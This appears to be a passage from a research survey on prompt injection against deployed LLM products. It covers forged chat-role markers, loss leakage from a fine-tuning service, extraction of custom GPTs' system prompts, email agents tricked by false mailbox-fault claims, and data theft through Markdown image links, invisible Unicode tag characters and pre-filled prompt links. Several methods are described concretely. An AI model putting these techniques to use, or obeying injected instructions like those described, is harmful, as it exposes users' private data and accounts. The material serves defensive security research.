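| Qwen3-235B | 17.5% | 54.8% | 27.7% |
| GPT-oss-120b | 0.3% | 51.4% | 4.1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.0% | 19.0% | 7.4% |
| GLM-4.5 | 0.3% | 20.3% | 1.6% |
| Kimi K2 | 5.9% | 29.3% | 7.9% |
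| Grok-2 | 6.2% | 19.3% | 2.5% |

Using the target model's own markers raised the average success rate across the six models from about 5% to 32%, while using the wrong markers raised it to less than 9%. On InjecAgent, a second benchmark, wrong markers often did worse than no markers. Against GLM-4.5, the attack worked 57.2% of the time with the model's own markers and never more than 0.3% of the time with any others.

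Some wrong markers worked because they resembled the right ones. Attacks using Kimi's markers succeeded 47.0% of the time on Qwen, almost as often as those using Qwen's own. Chang and colleagues measured the resemblance by comparing how a model encoded two sets of markers. Attacks generally succeeded more often when the encodings were more similar.

The markers of closed models are secret, but an attacker can try those of an open model from the same company. On AgentDojo, the markers of OpenAI's open model GPT-oss raised the attack success rate against GPT-4o from 6.4% to 40.1%, and Grok-2's markers raised it against Grok-3 from 8.2% to 37.0%. The markers of Gemma 3, Google's open model, barely raised it against Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 8.2% to 10.3%. On InjecAgent, Gemma's markers helped more against Gemini, but Qwen's worked better still. Knowing which company made a model can therefore help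 an attacker, but that company's open model doesn't always provide the most effective markers.

These figures allow a rough estimate of how much fingerprinting helps an attacker. An attacker who picked one of the tested sets of markers at random would succeed about 12% of the time on the six open models. Identifying the model correctly 80% of the time, as AdaptPrint did in its own test, would raise that to about 28%, assuming that fingerprinting works equally well on these models and that its mistakes are random. For this technique, imperfect identification would still provide most of the benefit of knowing the model.

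Chang and colleagues also found a way to attack a model without identifying it. They joined the markers of all six open models in one payload, so it always included the right ones. In tests on Qwen, GPT-oss and Llama, this beat the plain attack every time, and the results varied much less than when the attacker guessed a single set. Payloads that began with markers similar to the target's own did better, so an attacker who knew the model would still have an advantage. The method works only if the attacker's collection includes the right markers or similar ones.

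Weaker evidence suggests that the exact markers may not matter on some recent models. In a 2026 forum post, Fisher, who runs a one-person research company, describes placing a harmless test instruction in a tool result read by Claude Opus 5. The model never obeyed the plain instruction, but it obeyed in five of six trials when the instruction followed a forged marker in the style of Meta's Llama 3. Six trials are too few for a reliable rate, and the instruction was so obviously artificial that a model might have treated it as a test to pass. One of the other models Fisher tested reasoned this way.

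A harness can try to remove anything in a tool result that looks like a role marker, but this works only if it recognises the forgery. When Chang and colleagues randomly changed 10% of the characters in the markers, their attacks still succeeded more often than the plain attack on all three models they tested. The models recognised damaged markers that a simple filter would miss. Replacing letters with lookalikes from other alphabets reduced the success rate to about that of the plain attack.

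### Signals from a provider's fine-tuning service

An attacker who knows the provider may also find ways to get more information out of the model. An effective payload is much easier to find if the attacker can see how likely the model is to give the desired output, not only whether it did. Providers of closed models have mostly stopped sharing these probabilities in full. In *Fun-tuning*, Labunets, Pandya and colleagues (2025) recovered a similar signal from Google's fine-tuning service for its Gemini models.

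A customer of such a service uploads example inputs with the outputs the model should learn to give. The service reports a training loss for each example, which is high when the model considers the output unlikely. Labunets and colleagues uploaded inputs containing candidate injections, paired with the output an attacker would want. They also set the learning rate, which controls how much the model changes, almost to zero. The model then stayed essentially the same, and the loss described the original Gemini. Their experiments suggested that

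$$L(x,y) \approx K(x) - \log P_{\theta}(y \mid x)$$

where $L$ is the reported loss, $P_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model answers input $x$ with output $y$, and $K(x)$ is an unknown amount that depends on the input. This is almost the quantity that Hofer and colleagues' attacker tries to maximise. Because $K$ also changes when the attacker edits the input, the signal is noisy. Even so, the candidate with the lowest loss was usually among the best ones.

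The service returned the losses in shuffled order, but it used the same order for every upload of the same size. The researchers recovered that order by uploading a series of answers, each more corrupted than the last, so each should have a higher loss than the one before.

They used the signal to choose 20 tokens to place before and 20 to place after each of 40 handwritten injections. To check whether the signal mattered, they ran the same search with random numbers in place of the losses.

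| Target | Handwritten injection | Search with random numbers | Search with leaked losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 42.5% | 61.3% | 82.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 27.5% | 43.8% | 65.3% |

The leaked signal therefore added about 21 percentage points on both models. Trying many random variations and keeping the best one added nearly as much. Without that comparison, the leak's effect would have looked about twice as large as it was.

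Attacks made on Gemini 1.0 Pro also worked on other versions of Gemini. They succeeded between 49% and 56% of the time on 1.5 Flash and 86.5% of the time on the newer 2.0 Flash. But the random search succeeded 82.5% of the time on 2.0 Flash, so the leak had contributed little there. Labunets and colleagues suggest that the newer model may have been better at following instructions, including injected ones.

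Fine-tuning was free at the time, so all of the attacks together cost less than $10, but each took about 15 hours on 1.0 Pro and 60 hours on 1.5 Flash. The researchers reported the problem to Google on 18 November 2024. In early April 2025, Google set a minimum learning rate and required the service to process at least four examples at a time, so that customers could no longer match a loss to a single input. These limits also give honest customers less control over their training. Labunets and colleagues note that some other providers' settings did not rule out a similar attack.

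### Whether hiding the model helps

Some application makers keep the name of their model secret, partly to reduce their exposure to attacks designed for it. AdaptPrint's results show that outsiders may be able to discover the name anyway. Often the information is already public. Some services name their model so that customers know what they are paying for, and *The 2025 AI Agent Index* identifies the model families behind most of its 30 agents.

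With so few major suppliers, an attacker can also prepare a payload for each and send all of them, as Chang and colleagues did with their combined markers. Other attacks need no preparation for a particular model. Yin and colleagues' attacker succeeded on six models it had never practised on, and participants in the Arena beat every model without being told which one they were attacking.

However, the participants in the Arena could see the result of each attempt and try again. Keeping the model secret is more useful against someone who gets one attempt and no reply, such as an attacker who emails a stranger's assistant. If that attacker uses forged role markers, a wrong guess about the model could cut the chance of success to almost nothing. Identifying the model first would often require access to the application or a long visit to the attacker's website, and an attacker who only sends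 an email gets neither.

Keeping the model secret also has a downside for the application's customers. When researchers publish an attack on a certain model, customers who don't know which model their product uses can't tell whether the attack affects them and have to rely on the product's maker to find out. A determined attacker can still identify the model by fingerprinting.

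## Tests of deployed applications: how much the product around the model matters

Most of the attacks described so far ran in test harnesses, where researchers decide everything the model reads. A finished product adds its own instructions, may rewrite what the user types, and controls which tools the model can use. Several teams have attacked such products and found that the software around the model sometimes stops an attack by accident and sometimes removes protection the model would otherwise have had.

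### Accidental obstacles in 2023

Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Prompt Injection attack against LLM-integrated Applications*, first tested ten commercial applications, two from each of five categories such as writing assistants and business analysis. They tried the injection methods known at the time, five times each. Seven applications never produced the output the researchers wanted. Of the other three, two were general chatbots, which answer almost any question anyway, and one only printed the requested words inside a piece of web code.

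The applications had resisted the attacks because of how they handled text. One, which listed the pros and cons of a user's decision, first reworded whatever the user had typed. This removed the special characters that some attacks relied on, and the application then listed the pros and cons of the attack itself. Other applications displayed only answers in a fixed format, or worked through several steps with a time limit, so a hijacked answer might never reach the screen.

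The researchers then built HouYi, a program that adapts its attack to each application. A language model reads the application's documentation and its answers to sample questions to infer what the application does and how it formats its output. HouYi then writes an input that begins like a normal request, signals that the earlier task is over (for example, by switching languages), and ends with the attacker's question, worded to fit the expected format. If this fails, HouYi changes the opening and the signal and tries again.

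HouYi succeeded on 31 of 36 applications, and ten vendors, including the maker of the note-taking service Notion, confirmed the findings. An attacker could copy a product's hidden instructions or use its paid model for free. The accidental obstacles had stopped particular payloads but offered little protection once the attacker wrote a new payload for each product.

Liu and colleagues drew the applications from SuperTools, an online list of popular AI tools, and kept those that worked, had clear documentation and didn't have a waiting list. The sample therefore leaves out internal company software and products that were hard to access. All the attacks were direct injections, so the study doesn't show whether an outsider could have hijacked these products through an email or web page.

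### Products that consist mostly of instructions

Some products add very little to the model. A custom GPT is a version of ChatGPT that anyone can create by writing instructions, uploading files and, optionally, connecting outside services. OpenAI supplies the model and the software around it, so most custom GPTs differ mainly in their instructions and files.

Wei, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy and Security Threat for OpenAI GPTs*, tested whether custom GPTs could keep their instructions secret. They divided a list of 100,000 GPTs into three groups by number of conversations and randomly sampled 10,000 from the groups. Simple requests extracted the instructions from 95.1% of the sample. Requests disguised as other tasks, such as translation, raised the total to 98.8%, although the researchers had to rewrite some of these requests by hand. They had no official copies to check the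 extracted instructions against, so they repeated the extraction on 500 of the GPTs for which simple requests had worked. About 80% of the instructions came back almost identical each time.

Of the 10,000 custom GPTs, 2,157 had a defence in their instructions, such as an order to keep the instructions confidential. Simple requests still worked on 77.5% of these, and only 2.5% revealed nothing at any stage. The study's figures imply that simple requests worked on every GPT without a defence, so the defences helped a little. Longer defences worked better, especially those with examples of requests to refuse.

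Applications on other companies' platforms share the weakness found on OpenAI's. *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (Yang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested 200 applications on each of six platforms, run by OpenAI, Quora, ByteDance, Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. The researchers chose applications that varied in popularity, function and category, and tried the same public collection of attacks on all of them. Depending on the platform, 81.0% to 93.5% of the applications revealed their instructions. The researchers counted a leak only if the developer confirmed it, or if the same content came back in at least seven of ten attempts and two reviewers agreed. About 52% of the applications that leaked had instructions meant to prevent it.

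Yang and colleagues also looked for the reason inside the models. They found that as a model starts to answer, its attention (the weighting that sets how much each part of the input affects the next token) shifts from the defensive instruction towards the attacker's request. They counteracted this shift with a soft prompt placed after the defensive instruction. Using a soft prompt requires access to the model's weights, which a platform may have but the maker of a single application usually doesn't.

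Both studies sampled only public applications, which may be less carefully made than companies' internal ones. They also measured a relatively easy attack, because the model only has to repeat text it already has. The damage is usually limited to a copied product, but 1.6% of the leaking applications in the six-platform study exposed secrets such as passwords for other services. One popular travel planner's instructions contained its key to a paid map service, so anyone who extracted them could use the service at the developer's expense. Of the custom GPTs, 1,568 were connected to outside services, but Wei and colleagues didn't test whether an attacker could misuse those connections.

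### Plugins that undo the model's protection

The maker of a website chatbot plugin can change how messages reach the model, unlike the maker of a custom GPT. Eight of the 17 plugins that Kaya and colleagues studied let visitors forge the conversation history. This undermines the training that teaches models which message sources to prioritize, because that training relies on examples of users trying to override the system prompt, and a forged developer message looks different from those examples.

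Kaya and colleagues measured the effect on a simulated sales assistant for a brand of water bottles. They tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025, with ten trials per setting, and placed similar attack instructions in different message roles. Text in the "assistant" role looks like something the model said earlier, and text in the "system" role looks like the developer's instructions. The table shows average results for five OpenAI models, because the Claude and Gemini models didn't accept extra system messages.

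| Attacker's goal | The shop's own system prompt | Sent as the user | Forged as the assistant | Forged as the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Get the chatbot to write code | No strict limits | 0% | 52% | 98% |
| Get the chatbot to write code | Forbids unrelated tasks | 0% | 22% | 62% |
| Get the chatbot to write code | Also forbids coding | 0% | 0% | 24% |
| Post a malicious link through a staff notification tool | No strict limits | 2% | 4% | 30% |
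| Post a malicious link through a staff notification tool | Forbids unrelated tasks | 0% | 34% | 40% |
| Post a malicious link through a staff notification tool | Also forbids coding | 2% | 36% | 60% |

The models almost always resisted when the plugin kept the visitor's text in the user role. When attackers forged roles, a stricter system prompt reduced unwanted coding, but misuse of the notification tool became more common. Adding rules against hijacking to the tool's own instructions worked better and cut attack success rates by 40% to 75%.

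Claude Sonnet 4 never misused the tool when the attack came from the user, but always did when the same attack was forged to look like the model's own earlier message. The three Gemini models misused the tool every time even when the attack came from the user, so a correctly built plugin would not have protected a site that used them.

The forgery also worked on live websites. The researchers randomly chose 300 sites that used the most popular plugin and tried to extract each chatbot's system prompt. Asking for it worked 1% of the time, but a forged assistant or system message worked about 55% of the time. At least one method succeeded on 219 sites (73%).

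### One plugin, thousands of sites

A flaw in a plugin affects every site that uses it, because the forged message enters the conversation before any model reads it. The most popular plugin alone was on about 4,000 sites. The choice of model affects only how often the message works.

Kaya and colleagues found these sites by searching Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for the distinctive code that each plugin leaves in a page. The search returned 10,417 sites in August 2024. They had excluded enterprise services such as Zendesk and Intercom, as well as plugins that had very few users or that they could not run themselves, so the results describe small organisations better than large companies. Only 125 of the 200 sites they spot-checked had a working chatbot. At that rate, about 5,000 of the roughly 8,000 sites with a flawed plugin would have one.

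The researchers reported the flaw in October 2024. By December, the maker of the most popular plugin had protected thousands of sites by moving the conversation history to its own servers, where visitors can't edit it. The maker of the second most popular plugin added a warning to its logs but still accepted forged messages, because some of its customers' systems rely on changing the history. The number of sites using the seven plugins without a fix grew from about 3,800 in August 2024 to about 5,700 in April 2025.

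Plugins can also expose a chatbot to indirect injection. Fifteen of the 17 could copy website text for the chatbot to use, without separating the shop's own descriptions from customers' reviews. Seven of them gave the copied text the authority of a system message. In the simulation, a planted review contained instructions for the chatbot to search for a competitor's product and show the results. Averaged over all 11 models, the attack worked 32% to 41% of the time when the plugin added the review to the system prompt, but only 6% to 13% when it marked the review as output from a tool.

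The researchers chose 100 real online shops at random from those using the most popular plugin and asked the chatbots about existing reviews rather than planting new ones. Thirteen chatbots gave specific details, so a malicious review could have reached them the same way. The true share may be higher, because some chatbots refused to discuss customers and the researchers asked each one at most five questions.

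### Email agents and false claims about the mailbox

An email agent is more exposed than a shop's chatbot because anyone can send it text, and it can often forward or delete messages. In *Your Mailbox Is Mine* (2025, updated in 2026 with newer models), Wu, Nan and colleagues tested 63 email applications and hijacked every one.

The researchers first ran controlled trials to compare ways of writing the attack email. They built agents with four common development frameworks and six models, and gave the attacker four goals: stealing private messages, sending phishing emails to the user's contacts, showing the user a false answer, and filling or emptying the mailbox. They tested each way of writing the email in 480 trials.

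| How the attack email was written | Success |
|---|---|
| Plain commands, using four known templates | 4.6–8.1% |
| GCG string, prepared offline | 5.0% |
| Language model told only the attacker's goal | 14.4% |
| Language model told to write like an email administrator | 22.5% |
| PAIR, prepared offline | 26.0% |
| TAP, prepared offline | 33.1% |
| False claim about the state of the mailbox | 73.5% |

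In PAIR, a language model repeatedly rewrites a message after seeing how a target responds. For this and the other two offline methods, the researchers developed each email against older open models and then sent it unchanged. These emails may have done worse partly because the models used to prepare them were weak. The administrator-style emails are a fairer comparison with the false claims, since the same attacking model, DeepSeek-R1, generated both.

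A plain command to forward private email conflicts with the user's request, and its harmful purpose is obvious. The successful emails instead reported a technical fault that was supposedly stopping the agent from finishing the user's task, and presented the attacker's action as the fix. The agent could then carry out the action while still appearing to work for the user. In the automated attacks of Wang, Yin and their colleagues, the most effective strategy was also to present the attacker's action as a step towards the user's goal.

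The false fault was the most important part of the email. Without it, the success rate fell to 23.1%, even though the email still explained why the action was necessary. With the fault but without that explanation, the rate was 40.4%. Reviewers read the models' reasoning in all 353 successful trials and judged that the model had treated the fault as real every time. A model's written reasoning may not show what caused its action, so the effect of removing the fault is stronger evidence.

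Existing email filters would probably have missed most of these messages, since four widely downloaded spam and phishing detectors flagged only 5.0% to 9.2% of them. The detectors look for signs of an attempt to deceive a person, such as suspicious links or requests for a password, but these emails were written for a machine.

### Testing the real email applications

The researchers then tried to steal a planted billing email from the 63 applications. They tested each application with Gmail on all six models, then with up to ten email services on GPT-5.2. They count 870 tests, but the 63 combinations of GPT-5.2 and Gmail appear in both sets, which leaves 807 different combinations. The theft succeeded in every test, after an average of 1.84 attempts in the comparison of models and 1.89 in the comparison of email services.

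| Model | Success in the controlled trials | Average attempts per real application |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57.5% | 2.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.0% | 2.11 |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 1.92 |
| Qwen3.5 | 78.8% | 1.57 |
| GLM-4.6 | 82.5% | 1.63 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 85.0% | 1.41 |

The researchers reached the 100% success rate by sending emails until one worked. In the comparison of models, they needed 696 attempts for 378 successes, a rate of 54% per attempt. In the controlled trials, the same kind of theft had worked 77% of the time. The finished applications therefore seem to have made each email less likely to succeed, but not by enough to stop someone who could send several. Attackers would also know when to stop, because the stolen message arrives in their own inbox.

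A more resistant model delayed the theft by about one email on average. The email service mattered less, with averages between 1.73 and 2.04 attempts. The development framework also made little difference in the controlled trials, with success rates between 70% and 80% on all four frameworks. By contrast, Nguyen and colleagues found that fewer than a quarter of their successful attacks worked again in commercial coding tools. The email frameworks gave the agents much the same mailbox tools, whereas the commercial products may have differed more from the researchers' simple harness.

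Wu and colleagues searched GitHub and Hugging Face, two sites where developers share software, and found 104 candidate applications. They kept the 63 that could complete the tasks with a test mailbox. Fifty had both an official website and a history of published versions, so most were more than abandoned demonstrations. But the search would have missed products without public code, such as the assistants large email companies build into their own services. The researchers also ran the applications with test accounts, and customers may set theirs up more cautiously. Six of the 63 require users to confirm sensitive actions, which would limit the damage in normal use.

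### Checking the mailbox

Telling the agent not to trust email content barely helped. With four general versions of this instruction, attacks still succeeded 71% to 73% of the time. A specific warning about false claims of mailbox faults reduced the rate to 60.6%. When language models screened the emails for attacks, the rate was still about 70%, partly because real delivery errors and storage warnings are worded like the attacks.

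Restricting the agent's actions worked better. Progent, a system that allows only the tool calls needed for the user's task, reduced the attack's success rate to 26.7%. AlignmentCheck, which reviews the agent's reasoning and planned action, reduced it to 37.5%. Neither checks whether the reported fault is real, so a harmful action can still seem like a reasonable part of the task.

Wu and colleagues therefore built EmailStateGuard, which checks claims in emails against data from the email service. If an email says that the mailbox is full, the program looks up how much space is left and blocks the action if the claim is false. If the claim is true, the program checks whether the action makes sense as a response and fits the user's request. A full mailbox might justify deleting old messages, but not sending them to a stranger. None of the 480 attacks succeeded against this defence.

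The attacks had not been adapted to get round the defence, which was built to catch false claims about a mailbox. An email that gave some other reason for forwarding a message might still work. But the result shows that an application can stop a whole technique without making the model better at recognising it. The same approach could work in other applications that have a trustworthy source to check, such as a payment record or an order database.

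*From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, 2026) also places the main flaw in the application. The researchers built a test website whose server would send requests to any address the model supplied, and tried five attacks with seven models. The models differed substantially in how easily an attacker could misuse them. A less obedient model would make such a website harder to attack, but the server would still accept a dangerous address whenever the model supplied one. Because the researchers made the website insecure on purpose, the experiment doesn't show how common this flaw is.

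The researchers who tested the email agents reported their findings to the makers of the four frameworks and the 63 applications. All four framework makers acknowledged the problem, but only 18 of the application makers did. The reports led to 16 CVE numbers, which are identifiers in a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. The flaws were still unrepaired when the researchers published the updated study, so they withheld the numbers to avoid directing attackers to vulnerable products.

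### An illustrative estimate of exposure

These studies can help estimate how many applications a newly discovered attack on one model might reach. A rough formula is

$$E = N \times m \times u \times t \times h$$

where $E$ is the number of exposed applications and $N$ is the total number of applications. Of these, $m$ is the share that run on the affected model, $u$ the share that read text from strangers, and $h$ the share with tools that could do harm. The transfer rate, $t$, is the chance that the attack works in a given application.

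The example below compares 10,000 website chatbots with 10,000 email agents. It is illustrative, because nobody has measured all five numbers for the same group of products. Kaya and colleagues tried to identify the models that website chatbots used by asking the chatbots for their knowledge cutoff dates, but the answers were unreliable.

| Input | Website chatbots | Email agents |
|---|---|---|
| Run on the affected model ($m$) | 40% (assumed) | 40% (assumed) |
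| Read text from strangers ($u$) | 13% (shops whose chatbots used reviews) | 100% (anyone can send an email) |
| Attack works in one attempt ($t$) | 30% (assumed) | 30% (assumed) |
| Have tools that could do harm ($h$) | 1.9% (chatbots with any tools switched on) | 90% (agents that act without confirmation) |
| Exposed applications ($E$) | about 3 | about 1,080 |

Both columns use the same model and attack, but the attack reaches about 360 times as many email agents as chatbots because the products read and do different things. The chatbot figure may soon be out of date because it comes from April 2025, when 144 chatbots among about 7,600 sites had tools, two months after the plugin introduced the feature.

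Repeated attempts also raise the estimates. If each attempt had an independent 30% chance of success, at least one of ten would succeed about 97% of the time, and the estimates would rise to about 10 chatbots and 3,500 email agents. The real increase would probably be smaller, because some applications resist every attempt. The formula also assumes that the shares are unrelated. If shops that display reviews are more likely to give their chatbots tools, the estimate of three chatbots is too low.

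The reach of a plugin flaw has to be calculated differently, because the affected sites may use any model. The eight plugins that accepted forged histories were on about 75% of the chatbot sites in the sample, and forged messages or a simple request extracted the system prompt from 73% of the sites tested. If those rates held for 10,000 working chatbots, about 5,500 would reveal their system prompts. The attacker would not need a planted review or a chatbot with tools, but a leaked system prompt usually does less harm than a stolen email.

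## Case histories: the same technique found in one product after another

A flaw that researchers find in one company's chatbot often turns up in another company's months or years later. Researchers have reported three techniques in one product after another: leaking private data through image links, hiding instructions in invisible characters, and sending people links that open a chatbot with a prompt already typed.

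### Private data in image links

Most chatbots format their answers with Markdown, a simple notation in which one line of text can make the user's browser automatically load a picture from any web address. An attacker's instructions can make the model write such a line and put private data, such as a summary of the conversation, into the address. When the browser requests the picture, the attacker's server records the address, including the data.

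Roman Samoilenko published this attack on ChatGPT in spring 2023, and *New prompt injection attack on ChatGPT web version* (Willison, 2023) described it on 14 April. The picture was a single pixel, too small to notice. The injected text reached ChatGPT when a user pasted in text copied from a website that had secretly added to it. Johann Rehberger, who writes the security blog Embrace The Red, had reported the same weakness to Microsoft on 8 April and to OpenAI on 9 April. Embrace The Red's *Bing Chat* reports that a comment or advertisement on a web page could make Microsoft's chatbot send other text from that page to an attacker.

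The table counts months from Willison's note. Rows 2 to 4 use the date the case was reported to the vendor. Later rows use the date Willison wrote about the case, except the last, whose date comes from *SearchLeak* (2026), a report by the security company Varonis. A dash means the report doesn't name the model.

| Product | Vendor | Model | Date | Months | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
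| ChatGPT | OpenAI | GPT | 14 April 2023 | 0 | Declined at first, partial repair in December 2023 |
| Bing Chat | Microsoft | GPT-4 | 8 April 2023 | 0 | Fixed by 15 June 2023 |
| Claude | Anthropic | Claude | 12 July 2023 | 3 | Fixed within two weeks |
| Vertex AI | Google | – | 30 August 2023 | 4 | Fixed by 19 October 2023 |
| GitHub Copilot Chat | GitHub | – | 16 June 2024 | 14 | Blocked images from untrusted sites |
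| Le Chat | Mistral | Mistral | 22 October 2024 | 18 | Restricted images |
| Claude iPhone app | Anthropic | Claude | 17 December 2024 | 20 | Fixed |
| GitLab Duo | GitLab | – | 23 May 2025 | 25 | Limited images and links to trusted sites |
| Agentforce | Salesforce | – | 26 September 2025 | 29 | Corrected its list of trusted sites |
| Antigravity | Google | Gemini | 25 November 2025 | 31 | Called it intended behaviour |
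| Superhuman | Superhuman | – | 12 January 2026 | 33 | Fixed |
| Copilot Cowork | Microsoft | – | 26 May 2026 | 37 | Not stated |
| 365 Copilot Enterprise Search | Microsoft | – | 15 June 2026 | 38 | Fixed |

The first vendors responded in different ways. Microsoft limited images in Bing Chat to a few of its own sites, while Anthropic showed images only after the user clicked, according to Embrace The Red's *Anthropic Claude Data Exfiltration Vulnerability Fixed*. Google rated the Vertex AI flaw high impact but low likelihood, according to Embrace The Red's *Google Cloud Vertex AI*. OpenAI first answered "won't fix", according to Embrace The Red's *Data Exfiltration Vulnerabilities in LLM apps (Bing Chat, ChatGPT, Claude)*.

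When OpenAI did act, it added a check of each image address, but only on the ChatGPT website, not in the iPhone app. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability* describes how Rehberger got round the check by giving every letter and digit its own image. Nine of the 36 images still loaded, enough to leak a little text one character at a time.

Products built on models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral all leaked data because each harness had switched on image loading, a common web feature. The vendors fixed this by changing which images the products would load rather than the model. A more resistant model would still have helped, since the attack fails if the model ignores the planted text.

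The usual repair, a list of trusted sites, fails if any site on the list stores the data in a request or forwards the request to an untrusted site. Tenable (2025), a security company, found that ChatGPT's check accepted Bing links that redirected to other sites. Salesforce's list included an expired domain, which the researchers registered. Superhuman trusted Google's document site, where an attacker can create a form that saves whatever it receives. In 365 Copilot, Microsoft trusted Bing, whose image search fetches any image address it receives. EchoLeak, a 2025 attack on the same product, used a redirect on a Microsoft Teams site. An attacker who knows the usual repair can therefore check each new product for the same mistake.

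### Instructions in invisible characters

Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, includes a set of "tag" characters that most software doesn't display. Each one matches an ordinary letter, digit or punctuation mark. If $c$ is the number of the ordinary character, the number of its invisible twin is

$$t = c + 917{,}504$$

Capital A is number 65, for example, so its twin is 917,569. An attacker can convert a whole sentence this way and paste it into harmless text. A person sees only the harmless part, but the model receives both, and many models have learned to read the hidden characters as ordinary ones.

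Riley Goodside, who had made prompt injection public in 2022, demonstrated on 11 January 2024 that invisible characters could carry instructions to ChatGPT. Rehberger then used such characters to extract data from Microsoft 365 Copilot. A planted email made the model write private data in invisible characters inside a link, so the user couldn't see what a click would send.

| Product | Vendor | Model | Date | Months | Vendor's response |
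|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | OpenAI | GPT-4 | January 2024 | 0 | Resisted the attack in 2025 tests |
| 365 Copilot | Microsoft | GPT | August 2024 | 7 | Fixed before publication |
| Amp | Sourcegraph | Claude | August 2025 | 19 | Fixed |
| Gemini | Google | Gemini | September 2025 | 20 | Declined to fix |
| Antigravity | Google | Gemini | November 2025 | 22 | Listed data leaks through injection as a known issue |

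The Gemini entry comes from the security company FireTail, which tested several services in 2025. Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek followed instructions in hidden text, while ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude did not. Vulnerability therefore depends partly on whether the model can interpret the hidden characters and partly on whether the harness removes them first. FireTail tested finished services, so its results can't show which of the two made the difference. Amp, which ran on Claude, was vulnerable only a month earlier, which suggests that a filter may have protected Anthropic's own service.

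Removing the characters does little harm because they have few legitimate uses, the best known being the flag emojis of England, Scotland and Wales. But they can spread through ordinary copying. In a November 2025 note on Antigravity, Willison quotes a Twitter user whose display name ends in about 20 invisible characters, and anyone who copies the name copies them too. They spell "if asked about this", followed by a single letter, the start of an instruction to any AI model that reads the name.

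### Links that fill in the prompt

Many chatbots accept a prompt as part of a web address, so a link can open a new chat with a question already typed. Some also submit it as soon as the page opens. An attacker can put instructions in such a link and persuade someone to click it. The victim is usually logged in, so the prompt runs with access to their past conversations and connected accounts.

The harness passes this text to the model as the user's own message, so training the model to trust the user more than a web page doesn't help. The same was true of the forged conversation histories in website chatbots. The shared cause is again in the harness and a common web feature.

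Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Prompt Injection via ?q= Parameter in Web Interface* (2025) is an early report of the technique, predating the better-known cases at Microsoft and Anthropic. ChatGPT automatically submitted the prompt contained in a link, and the link could also specify the model. An attacker with a payload that worked on one model could select that model without having to find out which one the victim was using. OpenAI's first fix reached all users by 30 April 2025, but a week later Tenable found that the attack still worked. On 11 July, three days before the publication date Tenable had given it, OpenAI said it had limited automatic submission using a browser signal that shows whether a visitor came from another site.

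| Product | Vendor | Model | Reported to vendor | Published | Months after July 2025 | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | OpenAI | GPT | 15 April 2025 | July 2025 | 0 | Fixed at the second attempt |
| Comet | Perplexity | – | 27 August 2025 | October 2025 | 3 | "Not Applicable" |
| Copilot Personal (Reprompt) | Microsoft | – | 31 August 2025 | January 2026 | 6 | Patched 13 January |
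| Claude.ai | Anthropic | Claude | – | March 2026 | 8 | One flaw fixed, two in progress |
| 365 Copilot Enterprise Search (SearchLeak) | Microsoft | – | – | June 2026 | 11 | Patched |
| Rovo (RovoBlast) | Atlassian | – | – | August 2026 | 13 | Fixed |
| Copilot Personal (CoSnitch) | Microsoft | – | December 2025 | August 2026 | 13 | Patched 18 August |

LayerX, the security company that reported the Comet browser flaw, could get email and calendar data past Perplexity's checks by having the assistant encode it first. Perplexity replied that it saw no security impact. Microsoft rated SearchLeak, which used the same kind of link, as critical.

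*Reprompt* (2026) describes how Varonis researchers got past Copilot's protections with a prompt placed in a link. Copilot removed private data from its first web request but not from a repeated one, so the prompt asked for every action twice. The attacker's server then answered each request with new instructions based on what had already leaked, so the original link did not reveal what the attacker was after. The theft continued after the user closed the chat.

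*Three Vulnerabilities, One Click* (Luz, 2026), by a research lead at the security company Oasis, describes a chain of three flaws in Claude.ai. The website filled in the prompt but left the user to press Enter. Luz found that text inside certain HTML tags was invisible in the input box but still reached the model. A user who sent what looked like a harmless question therefore also sent hidden instructions to find a sensitive earlier conversation and upload it to the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude's sandbox did not stop the upload because, although it blocked most outside connections, it allowed connections to Anthropic's own servers.

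The third flaw helped the attacker reach victims. A redirect on Anthropic's website forwarded visitors to any address, so the attacker could buy a Google advertisement that displayed Anthropic's real domain. By the time Luz published, Anthropic had fixed the hidden-text flaw and was still working on the upload channel and the redirect.

That upload channel was already public by 14 January 2026, two months before Luz's report, when Willison described how the company PromptArmor had used it to steal files from Claude Cowork, another Anthropic product. Oasis Security's *Hijacking Claude Desktop Through the claude:// URL Scheme*, also by Luz's team, then used it a third time. In the desktop app, a link submitted the prompt without waiting for the user to press Enter, and a long harmless opening pushed the malicious part out of view. Anthropic changed the app so that the user has to send the prompt.

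Similar attacks also worked on two Microsoft products. When Varonis published Reprompt, it noted that Microsoft 365 Copilot, the business version, was not affected. Five months later it published SearchLeak, which used a pre-filled link for that product's search page. The link supplied the instructions and an image carried the data out. Microsoft's software neutralised images in finished answers, but the browser loaded them while the answer was still appearing.

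Varonis' *RovoBlast* (2026) divides such attacks into getting instructions in, evading checks and getting data out. Old techniques stay useful partly because an attacker who finds a new way to get instructions in can combine it with a known method of getting data out, as in SearchLeak. In Atlassian's Rovo, Varonis hardly needed to evade any checks, and the assistant's own web research tool could send the data out.

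In *CoSnitch* (2026), Varonis researchers asked Copilot why a link couldn't submit a prompt automatically. Its explanations included an undocumented setting that Microsoft had supposedly disabled. When the researchers added the setting to a link, the prompt ran. An assistant that can describe its own product may speed up this kind of search, although this is only one case.

### What the intervals measure

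The last image leak in the table came 38 months after the first, but the technique didn't take 38 months to reach the product. Suppose that a technique becomes public on date $p$, a product first has the features that make it vulnerable on date $v$, someone finds the flaw on date $f$, and the vendor repairs it on date $r$. The tables give $f - p$. The time during which an attacker could have used the published technique against the product is

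$$r - \max(p, v)$$

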